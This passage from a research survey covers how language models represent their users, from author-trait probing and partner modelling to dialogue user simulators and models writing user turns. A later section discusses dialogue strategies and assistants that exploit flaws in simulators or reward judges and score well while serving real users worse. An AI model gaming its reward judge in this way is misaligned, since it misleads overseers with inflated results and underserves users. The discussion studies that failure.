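All of these guesses might come from surface cues rather than a model of a person. Zaman and Garimella's results for age support this, since a 70-billion-parameter model barely beat a simple classifier. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that logistic regression and decision trees could detect gender and age in Reddit comments from numerical summaries of the text. Probing studies therefore need a text floor, the accuracy a simple classifier reaches from the words alone. When Desai and colleagues had a model reword texts to disguise their authors' style, the accuracy of two models fell from about 41% to 15% on reviews that six people had contributed privately.

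A reader has only the wording to go on, so a writer is harder to identify when the wording points to the wrong person. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and genders. The exam question was "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and a 45-year-old man wrote the most casual, about hockey season tickets. The third writer was 28. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 got between 23% and 35%, where guessing gives 33%, and they mostly assigned the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old.

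When Lee removed the options and asked for an age, Fable 5's guess for the teenager's answer was close only 26% of the time, and the three weaker models' guesses never were. Three short texts on one topic are too few to show how common such errors are, but they do show that a model can crudely equate formality with age, and that the strongest model's success depended heavily on being given the options.

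Desai and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a paper's topic from that of the rest of its text, using 34 recent papers on language technology. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about each paper's topic and asked it to name two people working on that problem. It named an author of the paper in 12% of cases, and in 53% when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and had to say who wrote it, it was right in 76% of cases. Topic alone therefore explains little of the result. But the last question differed from the other two, and a full paper contains many more specific clues, including citations of the authors' own work, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a model of the author.

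The best reply to the objection comes from an artificial setting. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings made up of two or three letters. Each string came from one of 40 hidden Markov models, simple processes with a few hidden states. The current state determines the probabilities of the next letter and the next state. An ideal predictor uses all the letters so far to estimate the probability of each state, but a shortcut that uses only the last few letters can also predict quite well. In the four main examples, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a rule that looks back 4 to 11 letters. Balcells and colleagues point out that accuracy alone could not rule out such a shortcut.

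They therefore trained linear probes on the activations. The probes recovered the ideal belief with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes trained on shuffled beliefs recovered almost nothing. In three of the four families of processes, the belief contains information beyond the probabilities of the next letter, and the probes recovered this too. The fourth family has no such extra information, and the probes found none. The researchers then overwrote the part of the activations that carried the belief. Inserting the right belief left predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated one made them much worse.

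So language models sometimes track a hidden source even when a shortcut would have worked fairly well. They needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before they predicted well, far more than most people type into a chat, but the processes that produced the letters were largely new to them, whereas they see text by millions of people in pretraining. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports related structure for numerical quantities. In a toy task, a model's activations lie on smooth, curved surfaces that correspond to the mean and spread it has inferred.

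### When a partner is worth modelling

A network may also learn about other people only as far as that knowledge helps it in training. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, showed this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. They used reinforcement learning to train small networks with a memory, rewarding them mainly for delivering soup. The partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served, and the network could tell its partner which job to do.

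The training did not require the network to describe its partner, but linear probes could read the partner's two speeds from the network's memory, and they became more accurate as a game went on. If a new partner with the opposite strengths took over halfway through, the network reassigned the jobs. In a separate experiment, networks that could not see their partner still adapted to how competent it was. They delivered soup at a rate of 9.43, compared with 5.8 for a network trained with only one partner.

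The researchers then trained a network with the same variety of partners but no control over their jobs. Its memory held much less information about the partners' speeds, even less than the memory of a network trained with a single partner it could direct. It still held some, since the probes improved during each game, so the "only" in the title is a little strong.

This objection applies less to pretraining. In Overcooked, a cook who can't direct a partner gains little from knowing the partner's speed, because the score counts soup. The pretraining loss directly scores predictions of people's words, so knowing about the writer helps even though the network cannot influence anyone. The objection applies more to later training, because fine-tuning with loss masking rewards knowledge of the user only where it improves the reply. Zeng and colleagues found that rewarding task success alone did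 little to teach an assistant to predict its user's next message, which also fits the Overcooked result.

Reinforcement learning over whole conversations is closer to the game with control. An assistant that asks a question or simplifies an explanation changes what the user does next, and its reward may depend on the outcome. If the Overcooked result carries over, such training should strengthen the model's representation of user traits that change the best reply, such as how much the user already knows, and do little for other traits. But the result comes from a network with 128 memory units in one game, so extending it to chat models is a large step. Mon-Williams and colleagues say that other environments still need to be tested.

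## User simulators in dialogue systems and how they failed

The networks in Overcooked learned about their partners as a by-product of making soup. Engineers who built telephone and booking systems had been modelling people on purpose since the late 1990s. They wrote user simulators, programs that play the user so that engineers can train or test a dialogue system without people. The early simulators are simple enough to inspect line by line, and researchers compared them with recordings of real callers. Their errors are therefore easier to identify than errors in what a chat model incidentally learns about its users.

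### Why builders wanted artificial callers

When somebody phones an automated service to book a flight, a speech recognizer turns the sound into words and another component extracts the meaning. A dialogue manager then decides what to do next, such as asking for the date, checking that it heard the city correctly, or offering a flight. Checking every detail annoys callers, but without any checks the system can book a flight to the wrong city. Researchers began to treat this as a series of decisions that reinforcement learning could improve. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes the hope that a system would learn a good dialogue strategy by trial and error.

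*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a chicken-and-egg problem. Engineers need a working system to record people using it, and they need recordings to train the system. A typical collection held on the order of 1,000 dialogues, while a statistical dialogue manager, which learned by trial and error, needed on the order of 10,000. A hidden person could play the system instead, but this was slow, and users tended to talk as they would to another person.

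If a new dialogue manager asks a question that the old one never asked, even a very large collection of recordings won't contain the caller's answer. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) points out that the best strategy may not appear in the recordings at all. A simulator, by contrast, can answer any question and can do so thousands of times a night.

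### From pairs of acts to goals

Most early simulators produced dialogue acts instead of words. A dialogue act represents the meaning of a message in a fixed notation, so "I'm flying from Boston" becomes provide(origin = Boston). This meant engineers didn't have to imitate the variety of human speech.

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the simplest version in 1997, a bigram model that predicts the user's act from the system's last act alone, with probability P(user act | system act). If 70 of 100 recorded callers named a city when the system asked for one, the simulated caller does so 70% of the time. Anything said earlier has no effect, so a caller who was leaving from Boston in one message may be leaving from Denver three messages later. Using more of the conversation would require far more data. With 50 possible acts, the model has 2,500 combinations to estimate, and conditioning on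 one more act raises that to 125,000.

The same three researchers then restricted the model to sensible answers. When the system requests a detail, their revised simulator needs only the probability that the caller supplies it and the probabilities that the caller volunteers one, two or more extra details. These probabilities roughly measure cooperation and initiative, but they still don't make the caller consistent.

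A simulator needs a goal to behave consistently. Scheffler and Young gave theirs a fixed goal and mapped in advance every path a caller might take towards it. This worked but tied the simulator to one task. Pietquin's 2004 model was easier to adapt to other tasks. It keeps a table of what the caller wants and makes each probability depend on that goal: P(provide the detail | the system requests it, goal). Each entry in the table has a priority, which determines how readily the caller would give up a preference such as a particular airline. Each entry also has a counter of how often the caller has already stated it, and the chance of hanging up can rise with that counter. Pietquin chose all the probabilities by hand.

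The goal has the same role as the type of writer, z, in the formula for predicting a message. Both are hidden causes that make one person's messages consistent with each other, but here an engineer wrote the goal down.

### Booking a table with an agenda

The 2007 simulator by Schatzmann and colleagues became the best-known design of this kind. Its state has two parts, a goal G and an agenda A. The goal consists of constraints C, which specify what the user is looking for, and requests R, the facts the user wants to find out. The agenda is a stack of acts the user has yet to perform. The simulator adds new acts to the top of the stack (pushing) and takes acts from the top (popping).

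Take an invented caller who wants a Thai restaurant in the north of town.

- Constraints: type = restaurant, food = Thai, area = north
- Requests: name, phone

The simulator converts each constraint into an inform act and each request into a request act, then stacks the inform acts above the request acts, with a goodbye at the bottom. After the system greets the caller, the simulator draws a small random number, here 2, and pops that many acts, which in words would be "I'm looking for a Thai restaurant."

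The system mishears the simulated user, confirms a Turkish restaurant, and asks how many people are coming. The goal had no party size, so the simulator adds people = 4 to the constraints and pushes an act to report it onto the stack. "Turkish" conflicts with the goal, so the simulator pushes a correction on top. It then draws 1 as the number of acts to pop, so it says only "No, Thai" and leaves the party size on the stack for a later turn.

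The system now asks whether Thai is right, which pushes a yes. The simulator draws 3, and the caller answers "Yes, a table for four in the north of town."

| Turn | Pushed after the system's message | Popped to form the user's message | Left on the stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | inform(type = restaurant), inform(food = Thai) | inform(area = north), request(name), request(phone), bye |
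| 2 | inform(people = 4), then deny(food = Turkish, food = Thai) | deny(food = Turkish, food = Thai) | inform(people = 4), inform(area = north), request(name), request(phone), bye |
| 3 | affirm | affirm, inform(people = 4), inform(area = north) | request(name), request(phone), bye |

If the system then offers a restaurant by name, the simulator records the name, deletes its planned question about it, and asks for the phone number.

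In symbols, the system's message m changes the state with probability

P(A″, G″ | m, A′, G′) = P(A″ | m, A′, G″) · P(G″ | m, G′)

where one prime marks the state before the message and two primes the state after it. The goal changes first, by a small step such as an added constraint, and the pushes then depend on the new goal. Each item in m triggers one push independently of the others, so the first factor is a product of simple probabilities. Few enough remain that an engineer can set them by hand, with no recordings at all.

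Schatzmann and colleagues wrote a simulated user by hand, without real data, and trained a dialogue manager on 60,000 conversations with it. The manager received 20 points for a successful conversation and lost one for every turn, and its average score levelled off at about 14 after about 25,000 conversations. They then tested the system on 40 people looking for bars, hotels and restaurants in a fictitious town. The speech recognizer got nearly 30% of the words wrong, yet the system found a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations, or 90.6%. A hand-written simulator can therefore train a usable system, at least for a narrow task. The trial did not compare simulators, and the researchers noted that the learned strategy was not necessarily the best.

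### Learning the caller from recordings

The next step was to fit the simulator to real users. Georgila, Henderson and Lemon (2005), in *Learning user simulations for information state update dialogue systems*, had already predicted the user's next act from features of the whole conversation. Keizer, Gasic and colleagues, in *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, kept the agenda but estimated the probabilities of its random choices from real users' behaviour.

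Neural networks let researchers drop the hand-written structure. From about 2016, researchers trained them to produce the user's next act or sentence directly from a collection of dialogues. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Serban, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) had already stated that a network that generates conversations word by word "must learn to simulate the behaviour of the agents in the training corpus". This is close to the first two premises of the argument about chat models.

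In an IBM experiment, Ben-David, Carmeli and Anaby-Tavor (2021, *Improved Goal Oriented Dialogue via Utterance Generation and Look Ahead*) trained T5, a Google language model, to identify what a customer wanted. One version also learned from unlabeled conversations to write the customer's next message. The table gives accuracy when the model saw only the customer's opening message.

| Training | MultiWOZ (11 intents) | SGD (86 intents) |
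|---|---|---|
| Labelled opening messages | 90.5% | 68.2% |
| Longer labelled conversations | 93.1% | 68.5% |
| The same, plus extra tasks including writing the next user message | 94.4% | 71.1% |

Learning to predict people's reactions apparently helped the model identify what they wanted. The evidence is only suggestive, because the extra tasks also included putting shuffled messages back in order. The MultiWOZ test had only 233 conversations, so the last gain on it amounts to about three conversations. The SGD test was much larger, but crowdworkers had written its dialogues by rewording the output of a rule-based simulator.

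Most developers now give a chat model a written goal and tell it to act as the customer, instead of training a simulator. In τ-bench, a well-known test of this kind, an AI agent handles airline and retail requests from a simulated customer, and software checks whether the final database is correct. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, repeated its 165 tasks with 451 people and 31 language models playing the customer. "Sim2real gap" is a robotics term for the difference between how a machine performs in simulation and in the real world.

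### How to tell a good simulator from a bad one

In their 2005 comparison, Schatzmann and colleagues used 697 recorded travel bookings, made with four systems. They gave each simulator a real conversation up to some point and compared its next acts with the caller's. Precision is the share of the simulator's acts that the caller performed, and recall is the share of the caller's acts that the simulator produced. If the caller said no and restated the departure city, while the simulator gave the departure city and the destination, both scores would be 50%. The results on conversations held out from training were as follows.

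| Simulator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 17.8% | 21.7% |
| Levin and colleagues | 38.0% | 31.6% |
| Pietquin | 40.2% | 33.4% |

Even the best of the three simulators missed two thirds of what callers did. Some of these misses are unavoidable because two callers in the same situation often say different things. A simulator can also raise its overlap score by always giving the most common answer, but a booking system has to handle uncommon ones too.

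Perplexity is a fairer measure for a simulator that assigns probabilities. It is e raised to the average loss, the same −log p that developers use in pretraining, so a perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely acts. But it still scores one step at a time, always given the real conversation up to that point. When a simulator runs freely, it has to continue from its own earlier messages, and small errors can add up.

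The 2005 comparison therefore also had each simulator hold 150 whole conversations and compared their statistics with those of the recordings. The rankings changed. Pietquin's model, the best at matching single responses, matched the recordings less closely than Levin's on how often callers completed a booking and how long it took. No single metric is enough to judge whether a simulator is realistic, and Pietquin and Hastie later surveyed the many in use.

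A more practical test is to train a dialogue manager on one simulator and try it on another. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues did this in 2005 in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, when researchers rarely tried learned strategies on real users. They found that a strategy trained on a poor simulator could perform well with that simulator but fail with a better one.

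Researchers who use language models as simulators have added their own measures. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine AI assistants on mathematics problems or documents, then checked whether ratings from simulated conversations agreed with the ratings people gave. *MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores only how human the simulated user sounds, using vocabulary statistics and another language model's judgments. Zhou and colleagues average six measures into a score out of 100: style, how users release information, how they ask for clarification, how they react to errors, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate it. One group of people compared with another scores 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

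### Goals that drift, and goals that don't

According to the 2005 comparison, callers in Levin's model had no goal, so they could keep changing their minds or repeating themselves, and conversations dragged on. Pietquin's model gave callers a goal, but the goal never changed. Real callers adjust their goals as they learn what a system can do. They also ask for things that a table of cities and dates doesn't cover, such as a window seat or insurance on a rental car. Schatzmann and colleagues found the simulated callers fairly realistic in the opening phase of a booking and less so afterwards, when people start to change the details.

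Language models prompted to play users drift when the prompt has little detail. Hathidara and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 play users from ClariQ, a collection of conversations in which people search for information, and varied how much information it had about each person. One score was the share of comparisons in which a judge model picked the simulated user as the more human, with 0.5 as the ideal. The other, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the simulated user resembled the specific person it was playing.

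| What the simulator received | Picked as more human | Resemblance to the real user |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the user's intent, behaviour and tone | 0.62 | 0.213 |
| Topic in a few words | 0.84 | 0.189 |
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.010 |

When given only a topic, the model sounded more human but behaved slightly less like the user it was simulating. Hathidara and colleagues attribute this to drift from the user's specific objective. This is a reason for caution when judging a simulator by how human it sounds. A score of 0.84 is not a good result either, because it means the judge could tell the model and the real person apart most of the time, but took the person for the machine.

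### Users who are too alike

In 2005, Schatzmann and colleagues found that simulated conversations varied too little in length under every model they tested. They suspected that real callers include a small group of experts, who know the system's limits and finish quickly, and a large group of novices, who get into long and often unsuccessful conversations. A simulator fitted to all callers at once doesn't reproduce the behavior of either group.

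Language models have a much larger vocabulary but a similar problem. In the customer-service tasks of Zhou and colleagues, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "thanks" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% of people's. When GPT-4o played a student in *SimulatorArena*, reasoning briefly before each message, it averaged 89.5 words per message, compared with 15.5 for people.

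People also differ a great deal from one another. Dou and colleagues found 34 pairs of participants who had worked on the same math problem with the same assistant. In 35% of the pairs, only one person reached the right answer.

Simulators do not always show less variety than real users. On ClariQ, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 used a more varied vocabulary than the real users did. On QULAC, a collection of very short exchanges about search queries, all six simulators in *MirrorBench* were more repetitive than people. Simulators repeatedly get the amount of variety wrong, but whether they show too much or too little depends on the task.

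Simulators match real users better when they are given a description of the individual user. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o extract a profile from each real conversation, with traits such as message length, grammar and willingness to push back, and gave it to the simulator. In the mathematics task, the simulator's messages shrank to 23.5 words, and the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77. In the writing task, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.70. But the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator was supposed to match, so the gains show what a simulator can do when the user is already known. With longer profiles, the simulator also followed fewer of the instructions about how to interact.

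### Users who are too cooperative

In 2005, simulated callers reached their goals more often than real callers and took longer to do so. Schatzmann and colleagues suggested that the models stayed on the line too long, since real people tend to hang up when a booking is going badly.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of this failure in simulators built on language models. The agent they tested, which was GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators and reached 77.8% with the most favourable one. Developers who relied on that simulator would expect about 22 failures in 100 tasks and get about 36.

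Two pairs of conversations suggest why. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gives its name and postcode in a full sentence, volunteers that it doesn't have the order number, and finishes in three turns. The human customer takes eight turns. He types a name and a postcode, has to identify himself again after an error, and answers "I am not sure" when asked which order it is. In the other task, the agent brings up the wrong flight reservation. The human customer repeats "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologizes, says it doesn't know which booking is right, and tells the agent to add three bags to the one they have been discussing.

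Prompting a simulator to act as a more difficult customer did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt for GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, telling it to release information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% that people produced on those tasks. Expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. Emotional language fell by half, although the prompt had asked for more of it. The overall score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. The test covered only one rewritten prompt and one model, so other prompts may work better.

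Fine-tuning did not guarantee realism either. All four models in the study that had been fine-tuned to imitate users or people, including UserLM-8B, scored below 70. Agents did worse with these simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. A small fine-tuned simulator did much better in *MirrorBench*, outscoring several larger models on sounding human, but that test did not include booking tasks.

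The 14-point gap is best treated as an estimate. The people were paid to play a role and had no flight of their own at stake. GPT-5 screened their conversations, and the researchers kept only those it rated as good role-play. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected six that a researcher had accepted. If the rejected conversations were the most careless or impatient, real customers may differ more from the simulators than the study found. But the newest models in the comparison, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the strongest, and their successors may play customers better.

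### Callers recorded under an older system

People adapt to the system they are talking to, so a simulator fitted to recorded conversations also learns patterns specific to that system. Levin's model included probabilities for how a caller would answer questions such as whether another airline would do. The systems in the 2005 recordings never asked such questions and mostly confirmed details instead, so Schatzmann and colleagues had to change the model's parameters before they could train it. They also could not obtain the four original dialogue managers, so they wrote a new one that behaved like an average of them. They pointed out that if the new manager behaves very differently from the originals, simulated conversations cannot match the recordings, however good the simulator is.

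The same difficulty limits comparisons today. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the ranking of five simulators stayed largely the same. They could not directly compare the new scores with the earlier ones, because their human customers had all talked to GPT-5.2. *MirrorBench* avoids the problem by showing the assistant the original conversation, so that the assistant gives roughly the replies the real user got. This makes comparisons of wording fair, but the simulated user never faces the consequences of its own messages.

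### Learning the simulator instead of the user

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, including behaviour that works only because of a flaw in the simulator. The bigram simulators of 2005 produced far too many dialogue acts per turn. A dialogue manager trained on them could learn to ask one vague question and let the simulated caller supply all the details. This would score well in simulation but fail with a real caller who answered only "Boston". Schatzmann and colleagues found that strategies did well against the poor simulator they were trained on and failed against a better one, which is the pattern this kind of exploitation produces.

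A system can also be designed to depend on a simulator's quirks. The drafting assistant of Zeng and colleagues recognizes dissatisfaction by its simulator's stock phrases, so it would miss annoyance expressed in other words. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* shows simulator quirks that an agent could learn to exploit, but the study didn't train an agent on the simulators. For example, an agent rewarded for success with simulated customers who give their details unasked has little reason to learn to ask for them.

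This failure is hard to notice when the same simulator is used for training and testing, because the flaw that raised the reward also raises the test score. This overlap is easy with language models because one model can fill every role. In most of the *SimulatorArena* experiments, GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played the user, judged how realistic the user was and rated the assistants. Dou and colleagues, aware of the risk, found no sign that models rated their own assistants more generously, and they checked the results against people's ratings, which did not involve GPT-4o.

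When Hathidara and colleagues kept GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the assistant and changed only the judge, the score for resemblance to real users ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81. It was highest when GPT-4o was the judge. GPT-4o and GPT-5 judged the simulated user more human than the real one more often than not, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. This may be because judges favour text from their own model family, or because the GPT models learned similar patterns of how people write.

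Simulated users also rate agents more generously than people do. GPT-5.1 filled in the same questionnaire as the people in the customer-service study and rated the agent's resemblance to a human higher than they did, by 55% of the scale. The benchmark's automatic check is no substitute for people's judgment either. Of the conversations it marked as failures, the customers judged 71% successful. They judged a third of the conversations it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes.

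Simulators can still be useful for comparing assistants. A simulator that makes every assistant look better by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so the high correlations in *SimulatorArena* and the inflated success rates on τ-bench can both hold. Simulators are also cheaper than human users. A simulated mathematics conversation with a profile cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

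### If the simulated user is inside the assistant

A chat model with a latent user model somewhat resembles a dialogue manager paired with a user simulator, except that training formed both together and nobody wrote down the user's goal or agenda. If the analogy holds, the simulators' failures should have counterparts in how an assistant treats people, but this needs to be tested. Simulator studies examined the messages that programs wrote in the user's place, and a chat model could write poor user messages while representing its actual user well, or the reverse. Unlike a simulator, a chat model also has a real person to correct it.

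If an assistant's estimate of the user's goal drifted, it would stop applying constraints the user gave earlier. Someone who mentions early on that she is vegan, then spends ten messages on table settings, would get a menu with butter in it. A researcher could test for this by planting a constraint, changing the subject and checking whether later replies still follow it. If the estimate never changed, the assistant would make the opposite mistake, such as recommending budget hotels after the user has said that her employer is paying.

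If a model's internal picture of its users varied too little, very different people would get advice meant for one default user, the person the model assumes when it has little information from the conversation. The novices and experts of 2005 are a good place to look for this first, since a picture halfway between the two would suit neither. If the model pictured users as more cooperative than they are, it would treat "ok" as satisfaction, expect people to volunteer whatever matters, and ask too few questions.

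Like old recordings, training data can contain conversations with outdated systems. WildChat's users were writing to earlier chatbots and had adapted to what those could do. A model that learned from them might expect small, self-contained requests and misread someone who assigns a week's work in one sentence. Comparing the model's guesses about users from different years would show whether its expectations are out of date.

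Exploitation would mean that training had fitted the assistant's replies to a picture of whoever gives the reward, including that judge's blind spots, and that the assistant then treated every user as that judge. The replies would score well in training but serve actual users less well, just as dialogue strategies did worse when tested on a better simulator. Asking the assistant whether it has understood its user could not reveal the problem, because its answer would be based on the same picture. The check has to come from the user or from a model that had no part in the training.

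## What chat models write when put in the user's place

The most direct way to find out what a chat model predicts about its user is to have it write the user's next message. After the model answers a question, a researcher adds the marker that opens a user turn and lets the model continue, without instructing it to play a role. This method requires control over the chat template, which companies don't give outsiders for closed models such as Claude, so the results come from open models.

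### A question, an answer and a user marker

Shekkizhar and colleagues ran this test on 11 open models: eight sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and the Chinese model GLM-4.7. The opening questions came from five benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and IFBench (tasks with strict instructions).

A message counts as a genuine follow-up if it refers to, reacts to or builds on something specific in the conversation. In one case, GLM-4.7 wrote two cover letters for a job at Google, then wrote as the user that the concise one was too long. Copying the original question doesn't count, nor does continuing the assistant's answer, planning a reply or setting an unrelated task. GPT-5.4-mini judged the messages and agreed with human annotators on 90.5% of those the annotators checked.

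The table shows results on GSM8K. Under greedy decoding the model always writes its most probable next token. At temperature 1 it picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities.

| Model | Correct answers | Follow-ups, greedy | Follow-ups, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
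| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.3% | 1.2% | 15.2% |

The greedy figures make the models look worse than they are. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to an exact copy of the question and spreads 22% over thousands of different reactions. Greedy decoding then produces the copy every time, because no single reaction is as likely. The temperature-1 column better reflects the probabilities a model assigns. Even at temperature 1, most messages are not follow-ups, and larger models are not reliably better. On IFBench, the 397-billion-parameter model scores 43.7% and the smallest model 27.7%, but several models in between score lower than the smallest.

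Each model family has its own typical failure under greedy decoding. Qwen3.5 models copy the previous question in 78.5% of cases. Asked how many arm-wrestling matches John lost, Qwen3.5-27B answers correctly and then, as the user, repeats the question character for character. The gpt-oss models repeat or continue checking the assistant's answer in 70.2% of cases, for instance by confirming that the last line has the required format. GLM-4.7 most often writes a plan for the answer it has just given (43.0%). In these messages, the model has not started writing as a user, and hardly any of them contain a mistaken picture of the user.

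To check that the measure responds to the conversation, Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off roughly the last quarter of each answer. GLM-4.7's follow-up rate on GSM8K rose from 1% to 55%, with messages such as "Complete your answer", and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0% to 24.2%. Qwen3.5-27B's stayed at 0%. They also added a question such as "What do you think?" to the end of the answer. When this was done to a poem about a eucalyptus tree, GLM-4.7, writing as the user, said that the poem was great but that they had asked for at least 350 words. Overall, the added question raised GLM-4.7's rate very little, but it raised gpt-oss-120b's from 1.3% to 25.7% on IFBench.

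Some follow-ups don't resemble anything a person would send. On GPQA Diamond, the gpt-oss models score between 17% and 21% even under greedy decoding, but in a published example the "user" opens with an internal formatting marker and works out whether a molecule is chiral. The judge accepted this because it builds on the answer. The measure is therefore better at detecting attention to the conversation than at detecting a believable user.

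The choice of questions also lowers the scores, because someone who gets the right answer to a school mathematics problem has little reason to reply. Shekkizhar and colleagues also gave the models existing multi-turn conversations with the last user message removed. Qwen3.5-2B wrote genuine follow-ups to 36.7% of the health conversations in one such set, compared with at most 2% on IFBench and GPQA Diamond.

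Training can change the rate without rewarding user turns. The researchers expanded 200 hard mathematics problems into about 5,000 multi-turn examples and used them to train Qwen3.5-2B to be a better collaborator. The training targeted only the assistant's replies.

| Qwen3.5-2B | GSM8K accuracy | Follow-ups, IFBench | Follow-ups, GPQA Diamond | Follow-ups, health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
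| Before | 62.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 40.3% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.5% |

The fine-tuned model also lost a third of its mathematical accuracy, so training it to collaborate may have only stopped it from copying the question, without teaching it about users. The reinforcement learning result is smaller but harder to explain this way, because accuracy rose slightly.

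### Requests out of nowhere

Chat models do much better at writing a user's first message. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens a user turn. The model wrote plausible requests, such as a question about what material to use for building a nest, and the researchers collected 4 million of these requests, with answers, as training data. More than half of the requests in one of their two datasets were for information, and the rest included creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics.

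The method also worked on models whose developers had masked the loss on the user's words, which is surprising if masking removes all training on producing them. Xu and colleagues suspected that the models had somehow memorized the requests in their training data.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues confirmed that much of this text comes close to recitation. They generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B in the same way and compared each with the model's published fine-tuning data, using a neural network that scores how similar texts are in meaning. One sample reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution, changing only the wrong options. Fine-tuning examples were much more likely to reappear if pretraining or midtraining had contained similar ones. Since those stages normally compute the loss on every token, this helps explain how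 a model can recite prompts that were masked during fine-tuning. It may not be the whole explanation, because a model trained by reinforcement learning also recited some of its training questions word for word, and many of those questions had become more probable during that training.

A good first message may therefore come from the developers' collection of prompts rather than from any particular person. A second message has to respond to the assistant's reply, and at this point Xu and colleagues found that the model sometimes stopped writing as the user, especially in the 8-billion-parameter version. Shekkizhar's team later measured this problem. Xu and colleagues added an instruction that restated the model's role.

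### Training a model to be the user

A user language model is a model trained specifically to write user turns. For *Flipping the Dialogue*, Tarek Naous and three colleagues built two, UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, from conversations in WildChat. They first removed near-duplicates, since a single prompt template accounted for 81,196 conversations. GPT-4o then wrote one general sentence for each conversation describing what the user wanted, such as recommendations of places to see in Algeria. The model receives this goal and the conversation so far, and learns to predict the user's next message. A conversation with three user messages gives four training examples, one for each message and a final one in which the model learns to produce a special token that ends the conversation.

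The researchers measured perplexity, where lower is better, on messages from people who were not in the training data. PRISM is a separate collection of conversations. The two base models are the Llama versions the researchers trained UserLM from, and the chat models are Meta's chat versions of the same two.

| Messages to predict | Parameters | Base model | Chat model | UserLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
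| WildChat, no goal given | 1 billion | 37.7 | 26.1 | 8.3 |
| WildChat, no goal given | 8 billion | 98.3 | 26.2 | 5.6 |
| WildChat, goal given | 1 billion | 29.1 | 16.1 | 7.8 |
| WildChat, goal given | 8 billion | 48.1 | 21.4 | 4.3 |
| PRISM, no goal given | 1 billion | 84.0 | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| PRISM, no goal given | 8 billion | 90.0 | 40.3 | 14.9 |
| PRISM, goal given | 1 billion | 53.5 | 20.8 | 10.3 |
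| PRISM, goal given | 8 billion | 40.9 | 36.3 | 7.4 |

UserLM-8b does far better than the base and chat models. It also beats USP-8b, an earlier user language model, which scored 30.2 on PRISM with the goal given. Its writing is more like that of real people, too. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, rated UserLM-8b's opening messages 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real users and 3% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's prompt asked for short messages and occasional typos.

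### Why the base models did so badly

The chat models predict users better than the base models they come from. This fits poorly with the argument that pretraining teaches a network to predict people and that later training partly undoes that learning. Taken at face value, it also conflicts with Chatterjee and colleagues' finding that conventional fine-tuning makes prompts less probable.

Without a goal, the 8-billion-parameter base model has a perplexity of 98 on WildChat, while a base model about an eighth of its size has 38. Larger base models normally predict text better, and it would be strange if this one had learned so much less about people. The gap suggests that something else is affecting the scores.

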